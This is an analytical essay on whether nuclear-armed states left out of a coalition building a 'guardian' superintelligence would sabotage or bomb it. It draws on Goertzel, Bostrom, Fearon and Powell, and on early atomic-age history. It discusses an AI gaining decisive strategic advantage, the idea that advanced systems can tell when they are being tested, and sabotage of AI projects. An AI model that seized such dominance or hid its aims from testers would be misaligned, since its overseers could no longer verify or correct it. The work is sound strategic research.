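# Preventive attacks on a decisive AI project by the states left out of it

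## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

A preventive attack on an AI project is an attempt by one state to wreck another's work on artificial intelligence before it gives that state power over the attacker. The idea comes from the history of nuclear weapons, in which states have several times bombed or sabotaged a rival's programme and at other times considered it but held back. The AI that might provoke such an attack is either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most cognitive work, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade.

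Suppose a state learns, from a public announcement or through its own intelligence service, that a rival coalition of states will soon switch on a guardian superintelligence. This is an AI far more capable than people, with the limited task of preventing catastrophes, including the building of rival AIs. The state has nuclear weapons but no share in the control of the project, which makes it an excluded state. The coalition promises, perhaps sincerely, that the guardian will protect everybody. Would the excluded state let the coalition finish the project?

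### What a guardian would do

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketched one version in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His AI would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a very large force of robots. Its fixed goals would require it to prevent any technology that could stop it from doing its job, to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods, and to avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary. Strong inhibitions would keep it from rewriting these goals or quickly raising its own intelligence.

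His case for building the nanny starts from the claim that technology can't be stopped, and that it lets smaller and smaller groups do more damage while governments become less able to monitor them. The nanny would give humanity time, possibly a great deal of it, to work out what should come next. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a later journal version, says the nanny may hold off the Singularity (the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence) either temporarily or forever. An excluded state therefore could not count on outlasting it.

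Goertzel saw two conceivable ways to install such a system. The most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do today, or one party could build it "without asking everybody else's permission". The danger of a preventive attack arises mainly in the second case.

*What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the usual source for the political side of the idea. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and interfere so little otherwise that people hardly noticed it. Bostrom thought that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop others from catching up, above all in technologies that mattered for its own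 security. He counted the end of arms races among the benefits of a singleton. He also warned that creating one by force while opponents still had significant power could be costly and risky, as could trying to prevent one.

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a newer definition that adds duration, under which the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers across every lever of power and sustain that position indefinitely.

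It is far from clear that any lead could amount to this. In a guest passage in Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate anyone. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This objection applies more strongly to a small laboratory than to a coalition of rich states, which would start with a large share of the world's output and armed forces.

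The harder obstacle for a coalition is the rival's nuclear arsenal. Patell and Guest point out that the holder of a decisive advantage would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold. AI might do this by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that let nothing through. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's counterargument that countermeasures could thwart such efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. But an excluded state could act without being sure that Fearon is wrong, if it found the danger likely enough.

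### Why a protector can look like a threat

Goertzel's rule against technologies that could stop the guardian from doing its job would first of all forbid a rival's superintelligence. Read strictly, it might also forbid a nuclear arsenal that could destroy the guardian's data centres. The excluded state would then lose both its means of catching up and its means of resisting. The clause about a strong majority of humans offers that state little reassurance. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so the clause might not apply even if every American objected to an action.

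Patell and Guest give two reasons why a promise by the guardian's owners not to exploit a decisive advantage is hard to believe. First, a penalty that would restrain a government today, such as a damaged reputation, may look trivial compared with what the government could gain once nobody can resist it. Second, governments change, through elections and coups and because the people in them change their minds. A rival may believe the present leaders and still fear their successors. The underlying difficulty is that a state growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, which political scientists call the commitment problem.

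Goertzel argued that the saying "absolute power corrupts" describes human psychology and need not hold for a machine with fixed goals. But the guardian's owners are human, and if they can amend its goals, they can turn it against outsiders. If they cannot, nobody can repair a mistake in the goals, and Goertzel conceded that the problem of specifying them precisely has no perfect solution. An excluded state has reason to fear either arrangement, and also to fear that even a well-intentioned coalition will lose control of its machine.

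Outsiders could not easily check, either. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Its aims are even harder to verify, since many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them. Secrecy would make all of this harder, because a foreign government could hardly expect to see more than senior officials in the project's own country. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the work, and Harry Truman did not learn of it while he was vice president.

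But a rival's ignorance also makes an attack less likely. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leading state is about to get one, or that the leader would use it to destroy other states. It may also expect the advantage to be temporary. Each doubt reduces the reassurance it needs. Publicly announcing a guardian would remove some of this uncertainty, because the coalition would be declaring that it expects to succeed and that it intends to forbid at least one thing the rival wants.

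### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes that an enemy is about to attack it. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. (Historians still argue over whether Egypt really was about to strike.)

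A preventive attack comes earlier than a pre-emptive one. The attacker expects no immediate blow but wants to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was preventive because Iraq was not about to attack the United States, and George W. Bush's administration feared what Iraq might one day do with weapons it turned out not to have. The administration called its doctrine pre-emption, which has confused the discussion since.

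Bombing an unfinished guardian would be preventive, because training an AI is not an act of war. The distinction between preventive and pre-emptive attacks becomes less clear towards the end of the project. If the guardian could disarm the excluded state soon after completion, then in the last weeks before completion that state would face much the same choice as if an army were approaching. It could act now or lose the ability to act. Its government would probably describe the attack as self-defence, and might well believe that it was.

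### The options open to an excluded state

From roughly least to most severe, an excluded state can spy on the project and copy it, bargain for a share in it, join the coalition, sabotage the project covertly, attack it openly through computer networks, bomb it, or go to war. It can also combine these. Spying is useful whatever else the state does, and the possibility of violence strengthens its bargaining position.

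Theft could in principle cancel the coalition's lead without an attack. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts think that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. But the thief must act in time and have enough computing power to run what it steals. If AI progress accelerates, as in Bostrom's scenario, a project that starts only slightly behind the leader may be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

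Bargaining could take many forms. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting foreign governments, including strategic rivals, buy shares and voting rights in the company that builds AGI, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some of the company's data centres could be located abroad, so that a government cheated of its rights could seize those on its own soil. He presents this as an alternative to "resentment and overt hostility". However, the host government could still regulate the company or halt its work, so a rival shareholder would have to trust the host's laws when they were under the greatest strain. Other bargains may offer much less. In one scenario in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a nuclear-armed state is caught secretly nearing a decisive advantage and offers the other nuclear powers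 token concessions so that they have more to gain from not attacking.

Joining the coalition usually requires more than buying a share. *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* quotes a proposal for drawing in a wider group of countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". A small democracy might easily accept that condition, but the rulers of a one-party state would be supporting a campaign against their own form of government. This report also counts a member as excluded if it receives benefits but has no vote on what the guardian does.

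Covert sabotage is deliberate damage, short of open attack, that the saboteur hopes to hide or at least be able to deny. It may delay a rival's project with less risk of war than bombing. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal, would use the standing threat of such sabotage as a deterrent. In an open cyberattack, the attacker gives up deniability, so the attack works as a warning but also makes retaliation more likely. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme.

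An air strike on data centres would do visible damage and probably kill people, and striking a nuclear power would risk the attacker's own survival. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they do not rule it out. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a state would be most likely to take a similar risk if its rival's AIs were evidently improving themselves at runaway speed.

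The state may also take none of these steps. It may race to build its own system and neglect safety to keep up, a danger that Patell and Guest mention. Or its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act.

### Nuclear programmes as evidence

Much of the evidence about how governments make such choices comes from nuclear history. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly liken the possible arrival of superintelligence to the birth of nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful because several governments have watched a rival approach the bomb, argued over whether to stop it by force, and then either attacked or refrained. Historians can examine what those governments feared and what happened afterwards, which they cannot yet do for superintelligence.

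A bomb programme and an AI project differ in ways that affect the decision to attack. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which must be made in specialised plants, and a test explosion shows that the builder has succeeded. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, finds no obvious threshold in AI development at which a rival should strike. It argues that intelligence about the other side's progress is unlikely ever to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. It also counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each of the two leading countries, more than either could hit in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

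Destroying the buildings may not destroy the project either, because copies of the finished software could survive elsewhere. A commenter on Grace's post remarked that a country breaking away from a shared nuclear project must build its own reactors and acquire fissile material, whereas one breaking away from a shared AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives. That exaggerates how easy it would be, because a large AI also needs a great many chips.

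The owners also differ. Private companies with ordinary customers do most of the leading AI work in the United States, so an attack on a project could also be an attack on commercial services. Rivals may not distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest quote research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted the success of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the company now called Google DeepMind. The analysts treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

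Of two further differences, one discourages an attack and the other encourages it. The reactors that states have bombed belonged to countries without nuclear weapons, while the leaders in AI, the United States and China, both have them. That is a strong reason for restraint. On the other hand, the Soviet Union was able to catch up by testing its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, and from then on each country could threaten the other. A working guardian would stop a latecomer from catching up in this way, because part of its task is to prevent a second superintelligence.

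## Why a state that is losing ground may strike first

A state that was late to build a guardian probably could not catch up, as latecomers to the atomic bomb could, so its leaders would have good reason to be afraid. But frightened governments usually don't go to war, and political scientists have argued for decades over which ones do, mostly using the great-power wars of the last two centuries as evidence.

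### Which side starts the war

Two theories give opposite answers about which state starts a war, and people confuse them because both explain war by a change in relative power. In power-transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in the 1950s, a dominant state runs the international order to suit itself, while a challenger that resents the order grows until the two are roughly equal. War is most likely around that time, and the challenger starts it because it is now strong enough to demand more.

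In the competing theory, the declining state attacks. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Jack Levy traced the motive for preventive war to leaders' fear of what will happen as their military power declines relative to a rival's. They reason that if war may come anyway, it is better to fight while they can still win. Dale Copeland later built a general theory of major war on the same idea in *The Origins of Major War* (2000).

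Germany in 1914 fits both theories, because it was a rising challenger to Britain but in decline relative to Russia. Levy's *Preventive War* (2011) recounts that German commanders were confident that for years to come they could win a war against Russia alone, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a two-front war against Russia and France.

Organski's theory suggests that an attack would come from the coalition building the guardian, at least if it resented the existing order, while Levy's and Copeland's suggest that it would come from the excluded state. There might be no power transition, because a coalition of rich countries may already be the stronger side, but Levy's theory does not require one. A limited shift can also provoke an attack, especially if the rival is about to cross a threshold of military power. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because the Trans-Siberian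 Railway would soon let Russia move far larger forces to East Asia.

But Levy also observes that weak states rarely attack stronger ones whose lead is growing, because they expect to lose. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the important exception. Copeland explains it as an act of desperation by leaders who expected trade restrictions to cut off the resources their country needed, and who preferred a gamble now to probable defeat later. An excluded state much weaker than the coalition would need either similar desperation or a way to attack that did not depend on winning a war.

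According to Levy, the motive is stronger when the shift in power is larger, faster and expected to be permanent. A rapid shift leaves less time to rearm, find allies or reach an accommodation. Leaders must also expect the rival to use its new strength against them, and must think that an attack now would work with losses they could bear. A guardian would cause a large, rapid and permanent shift. Whether the other conditions held would depend on how the coalition behaved and whether the excluded state had any attack worth trying.

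Copeland adds that the number of great powers matters. When there are several, a declining state can look for allies, and it hesitates to attack because even a successful war might leave it weak relative to the others. Both restraints are weaker when two states are far more powerful than the rest. This is roughly the situation in AI, where the United States and China lead, though their nuclear weapons also discourage an attack.

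### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there should always be some division that leaves each better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) found two convincing explanations for why leaders who know this still fail to agree on such a division before fighting. The first is that governments conceal their strength and bluff about their resolve, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. The second is that they can see a good bargain but cannot trust each other to keep it.

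Preventive war can happen even when neither side is hiding anything, because it comes from a lack of trust called the commitment problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee of restraint to a war, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

Fearon concludes that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect its rival to attack. In 1990, the worry in Washington was that Iraq, having conquered Kuwait, might come to control so much oil that it could dictate terms to countries that depended on oil. Nobody there thought Iraq would go on to invade America. In 1914, Austria-Hungary and Germany feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, where Russian support for the Slavs threatened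 to break up the Austro-Hungarian empire. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

An excluded state could therefore believe the coalition's promise not to attack and still want to stop the guardian, because once the guardian was in place, the state would be negotiating over trade, borders and its own political system with a coalition that no longer had to offer it anything.

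States could still negotiate over a guardian even if only one party can control it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) rejects indivisibility as an explanation of war in general. If two states would each have an even chance of winning an indivisible prize by fighting, they could toss a coin for it and avoid the destruction of a war. The obstacle is that the loser might refuse to honor the result. The same problem would affect a coin toss for a guardian or, more realistically, a contract to share it.

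Better information would not always prevent war. In the usual models of bluffing and misjudgement, a state that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always make the concessions needed to avoid war. Powell thinks this gives a bizarre reading of 1939. Britain grew more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler, because it became clear that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Disclosure might also make an excluded state more willing to fight if it removed doubts about whether the guardian would work.

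The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that both of his mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, add to a significant risk of war. Patell and Guest's model of how a leading state might signal restraint also starts from Powell's logic.

### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year forever. Each values next year's share at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Today the declining state would win a war for it with probability 0.5. Next year, when its rival's project is finished, that probability falls to 0.05 and stays there. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by *c*.

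Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − *c*, or 5 − *c*.

To head off the attack, the rising state can hand over all of this year's stake, worth 1. Its promises about later years are good only for as much as the declining state could still get by force. A war next year would bring the declining state 0.05 × 10 − *c*, or 0.5 − *c*. If that is negative, it will not fight and will get nothing. The best peace on offer is therefore worth

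1 + 0.9 × max(0, 0.5 − *c*).

If *c* is 2, war is worth 3 to the declining state and peace is worth 1. War and peace are worth the same when *c* is 4, and below that the state does better by fighting. It would therefore attack even if fighting used up most of the 5 it could expect to win. Splitting the stake equally every year would be a much better bargain, worth 5 to each side, but both governments already know that the rising state could take nearly everything next year.

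This example lets the riser dictate terms once power has shifted, as Fearon's model does. Powell is more generous to peace. He counts the most that a riser could credibly promise, which is everything except what it could win for itself by fighting. He also measures the cost of war as the fraction of the stake that fighting destroys. War follows if

δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

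Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are what the riser and the decliner can each secure by fighting, *B* is the value of the whole stream, and δ is the discount factor, set at 0.9. The left side measures how far power will shift from one year to the next, and the right side is what the two states would save by not fighting. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, each state could secure 4 by fighting today, and the riser could secure 7.6 next year. The shift is then 0.9 × 7.6 − 4, or 2.84, while peace would save only 2, so they fight. They would keep the peace if war destroyed more than about 26% of the stake. At that threshold, the declining state's own loss from war is about 1.3, far below the 4 it would tolerate if the riser dictated terms.

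The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls by the same total amount, but over nine years, by 0.05 each year. In the first year, it could get 5 − *c* by fighting at once or 4.5 − *c* by waiting a year, which is worth 4.05 − 0.9*c* today. A transfer of 0.95 or less makes up the difference, and the rising state has 1 to give. It can prevent war in the same way every year until the shift is complete. Powell reports a related result of Fearon's from 1996, for disputes in which each concession makes the rival stronger. As long as small concessions change the balance only slightly, the weaker side keeps conceding and war never occurs.

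A government might tolerate a rival whose AI improved a little each month, and never reach a point where attacking was clearly worthwhile. Switching on a guardian AI would be more dangerous if it changed the balance of power all at once.

Nuclear weapons affect this calculation more than anything else because they increase how much a war would destroy. Under Powell's condition, if war would destroy a fraction *f* of the stake, very patient states fight only when the declining state's chance of winning is about to drop by more than *f*/(1 − *f*). When *f* is a quarter, a drop of more than a third is enough. When *f* is a half, the drop would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Two states that expect to ruin each other should therefore never fight over a shift in power, however large.

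That conclusion depends on war being as destructive after the shift as before it. A guardian that could disarm its rival with little destruction would break this assumption, because the coalition could then enforce any terms it liked. If a war next year would destroy nothing and the other numbers in the example stayed the same, the declining state would attack as long as a war today would destroy less than about 71% of the stake. An all-out nuclear exchange would still destroy more than that, but a limited war might not.

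Fearon mentions that a rising state can give away some of the sources of its new strength, and may want to if this would prevent an attack. European states once did something like this under the name of compensation, when a power that had gained territory let its rivals gain some too. In AI, the obvious counterpart would be handing over chips or a share of control, provided the coalition could not take them back.

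Powell also describes how war can start even when the rival is not pulling ahead. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war would be cheaper than arming forever. President Eisenhower considered this in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship. An excluded state that had to spend a large part of its income just to keep up in AI might think the same way.

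### Choosing between sabotage and a strike

In the examples so far, attacking means going to war. A state that only wants to stop a project has less drastic options, some of which may succeed without a war. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how it might choose.

Let *s* be the chance that an attack stops the project, and *d* the chance that the finished project would otherwise lead to the state's subjugation. Let *V* be the value of its independence, *r* the risk that the attack starts a war, and *W* the loss in such a war. The attack pays if

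*s* × *d* × *V* > *r* × *W*.

In this example, *V* and *W* are both 100. An air strike has a 0.5 chance of stopping the project and a 0.2 risk of war, while sabotage has a 0.2 chance of stopping it and a 0.02 risk of war. The net gain from each depends on how likely the state thinks subjugation is.

| Chance of subjugation (*d*) | Net gain from sabotage | Net gain from a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1 | −17.5 |
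| 0.3 | 4 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 20 |

Sabotage is better than doing nothing once *d* passes 0.1, and so is a strike once *d* passes 0.4. Sabotage remains better than a strike until *d* reaches 0.6. Above 0.6, a strike is the best option because its greater chance of success outweighs the extra risk of war.

Leaders would have to guess *d*, and it may be smaller than alarmed officials suppose. Patell and Guest think a rival may doubt three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get it, and that the leader would abuse it. If a government gave each of these even odds, *d* would be 0.125. At that value, sabotage would barely be worthwhile and a strike would be foolish.

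The result also depends on *W*. If a war would be three times as bad as losing independence, no value of *d* justifies the strike, and sabotage is worthwhile only when *d* is above 0.3. A government that would rather lose a war than surrender might set *W* lower than *V* and strike sooner. Even two equally well-informed governments could reach different answers, because the values they give *W* and *V* depend on what they think a country is for.

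Levy considers similar factors for a limited strike on a rival about to cross a military threshold: how likely the rival is to respond, how much harm the response would do, whether the strike would prevent the jump in power, and how soon the rival could rebuild. The formula has no separate symbol for rebuilding time. If the coalition could restore its data centres and resume training within a year, the attacker would have risked war for a year's delay. That delay might be worth having if the attacker could use it to catch up or negotiate, but otherwise it would be worth very little.

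The formula also leaves out how a failed attack affects the coalition's intentions. If a rival tried to destroy a guardian that its owners meant to use gently, they might start to see it as a weapon. An essay on the History News Network argues that starting a war sends the worst possible signal about a state's motives and tends to unite others against it, as happened to Germany after 1914. Covert sabotage may avoid some of these effects, but only while the victim is unsure whom to blame.

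### How often fear of decline leads to war

Historians find preventive motives in almost every war. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But studying only wars leaves out the cases in which leaders feared losing ground and still kept the peace. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without fighting.

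In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) conducted what he described as the first general statistical study of the motive. He measured how often it was present when states fought and estimated its effect on the probability of war. It was often present but had no consistent effect. Levy, who has done as much as anyone to get the idea taken seriously, cannot think of a war for which the motive was a sufficient cause.

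This is strong evidence against any claim that decline leads automatically to war, but weaker evidence about a guardian. Levy points out that the usual statistics on armies, economies and populations track gradual growth well but miss sudden jumps, such as a large arms purchase or a technological breakthrough. A completed railway would hardly show up in them, and a completed superintelligence might not either. If Powell is right that rapid shifts lead to war, these statistics are poorly suited to detecting the effect.

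*Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) presents a model in which less probable but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. A decisive AI project fits that description fairly well, since it may fail but would change a great deal if it succeeded. The point about extreme shifts remains theoretical, because the study's evidence, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, supports a different prediction of the model, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

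Nuclear weapons have made preventive war between the states that hold them even rarer. Levy cites the strategist Richard Betts's estimate that such a war had a likelihood "close to zero" through most of the nuclear age up to the 1980s, while pre-emption was considerably more likely. The danger may therefore be greatest in the last weeks of an AI project, when a preventive attack starts to resemble a pre-emptive one.

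Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro challenge the theory by arguing that shifts in power large and fast enough to cause preventive wars usually result from a decision to build weapons. Fearon and Powell mostly treat these shifts as something that happens on its own, like economic growth. Debs and Monteiro argue that if the declining state can see its rival's decision to build weapons, it can threaten to attack, and the rival will not build them. War comes when the declining state cannot see what its rival is doing and strikes on suspicion, sometimes at a rival that was not building weapons. They use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their example.

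This objection matters a good deal here because a guardian is a deliberate project. It also makes disclosure look safer than Powell's account of 1939 does. An open project gives the excluded state a chance to halt it without violence, but only if the coalition would stop when threatened. If the coalition would press on regardless, the excluded state learns only when to attack and what it stands to lose.

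Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe in *An Economic Theory of War* that the models of Fearon and Powell predict a rising state will keep the peace and let time work in its favour. But Monteiro and Debs count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war. Observers who watch only the excluded state might therefore miss a decision by the coalition building the AI to fight before its project is finished, perhaps because it expects others to block its growth.

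Leaders are often wrong about decline, too. Levy suggests that before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, France feared the rise of Prussia while Prussia worried about French army reforms. Unless they were measuring different things, at least one had misread the trend. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". But in 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, called war unavoidable and wanted it soon. Germany went to war in 1914 and lost.

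The motive to strike first depends on what leaders believe, so a mistake can weaken it as easily as create it. In the mid-1930s British leaders expected Germany's military advantage to be temporary, and Levy considers this the critical reason for their policy of appeasement. Rendall and colleagues warn that fears of an AI-assisted first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fears were unjustified. Experiments in psychology also suggest that leaders who fear losing ground may be readier to strike, since people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

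Levy finds it plausible that democracies are more reluctant than other states to fight preventive wars, but he thinks it too strong to claim, as some scholars have, that they never do. Scott Silverstone describes that claim as long-standing and the Iraq war as a possible first exception. Levy finds a preventive motive in Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt, though other causes were also needed. One reason for reluctance is that voters may regard an unprovoked attack as immoral. Another is that an elected leader faces the political consequences of a war now, while a successor faces the consequences of waiting. Britain and France did not attack Germany when it sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, partly because, in Silverstone's reading, they feared that a preventive war would divide their own publics.

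If democracies built the guardian, many of the states with the most to fear from it would be autocracies, whose rulers face less of this restraint. Those rulers might also have a private reason to fight. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for its country if victory would improve the faction's chance of staying in power. The rulers of a one-party state might expect a guardian to protect their citizens well but also to end their own rule.

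## The American and Chinese atomic bombs, 1945 to 1969

The Soviet Union did not attack the United States to break its atomic monopoly, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep its lead. The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear plants in 1969 but did not attack them. If rapid shifts in power lead to war, the early atomic age should have been very dangerous, because one country had acquired a weapon that could destroy a city and its rivals were hurrying to build their own. The reasons for restraint differed from case to case, and some of them would not protect a guardian.

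### Stalin and the American monopoly

Soviet spies told Moscow about the Manhattan Project while Truman, as vice president, still knew nothing of it. This put Stalin in much the same position as an excluded state that discovers a rival's unfinished project. He copied the American project, and there is no sign he tried to wreck it. This is weak evidence of how hostile rivals would act, because the two countries were allies at the time. Stalin also seems to have underestimated the bomb, since his own programme stayed small until the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945.

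Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, had already given the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists closely followed that design in the device they tested on 29 August 1949. The American lead had lasted four years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, had predicted a lead of no more than three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme.

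Stalin left no known explanation of why he didn't attack during those four years, probably because nobody suggested it. He had no bomber that could reach the American plants in Tennessee and Washington State and return. His army could have overrun much of Western Europe, but that would have started the war he feared without damaging the plants. The Soviet Union had also just lost some 27 million people in the Second World War.

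Stalin could also tolerate the American monopoly for a while. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, and the Soviet army in central Europe gave him a deterrent. In May 1949 a committee reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The monopoly was far from a decisive strategic advantage, and Stalin had good reason to think he could end it.

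Stalin had no useful way to attack, and the same lack would restrain many excluded states today, though not those with long-range missiles. His other reasons for not attacking depended on the American monopoly being weak and temporary, whereas a guardian that worked as its builders intended would be strong and lasting.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly under certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, set them out on 14 June in a speech known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic activities dangerous to world security, and inspect and license the rest. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made fissile material, and alone be allowed to research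 atomic explosives. Baruch argued that the Authority "must itself be the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge" because it might otherwise fail to recognise cheating.

An institution that alone controls a dangerous technology, and stays permanently ahead of everyone it polices, is close to a guardian run by people. Baruch expected the monopoly to make policing easier, because if only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, seeing anyone else do it would be an unmistakable warning.

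Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties for possessing a bomb or the material for one, for seizing the Authority's plants or obstructing its work, and for running a dangerous project without a licence. Under his plan, no great power could use its United Nations veto to escape punishment. He justified this by the shortage of time, since he thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world, much as Bostrom later suggested placing some of an AGI company's data centres abroad.

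The order of the steps mattered as much as the terms. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge only once the control system was working. Until then, other countries would have to let the Authority survey their raw materials and trust the Americans to complete the later stages. Baruch said that a country asked to give up a winning weapon, by which he meant the United States, needed "more than words to reassure it". Countries asked to give up their chance of building such a weapon could have made the same demand.

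The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days by reversing the order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko proposed destroying existing atomic weapons and banning their manufacture and use. Each government would have enforced the ban through its own laws, so the Americans would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. Each side asked the other to take the first irreversible step, and the commitment problem was an obstacle to both proposals.

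Delegates other than the Soviets also criticized the veto clause, privately calling it "unrealistic", according to Time's *International* report. On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), who covered the vote for the New York Herald Tribune, wrote that Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and it went no further.

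Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. The Soviet crash programme to build a bomb was ten months old when Baruch presented the plan. An excluded state might likewise negotiate over a share in a guardian while still building its own, and the coalition would find it hard to tell whether that state was negotiating seriously.

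The Soviet Union could refuse Baruch's terms without attacking anyone because it was still free to build its own bomb. If a coalition offered similar terms for a guardian that was almost finished, a state that refused could not expect to remain free to build its own.

### The American debate about striking first

While the Soviet Union was catching up, some Americans wanted to attack it before the United States lost its advantage. That would have been an attack by the leader on a latecomer, the reverse of an excluded state attacking a guardian. RAND analysts have since found that states may fight to keep a monopoly, and a coalition ahead in AI might be tempted to do the same.

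Much of the pressure for preventive war came from the air force. Gentile (2000) explains in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that air planners saw strategic bombing more as a way to win wars than to deter them. There was no complete defence against bombers, so it seemed logical to destroy the enemy's on the ground. As one general put it, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." In the summer of 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly supported starting a war to compel peace, and the White House disowned the speech. The air force suspended Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of the Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Truman told the country that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

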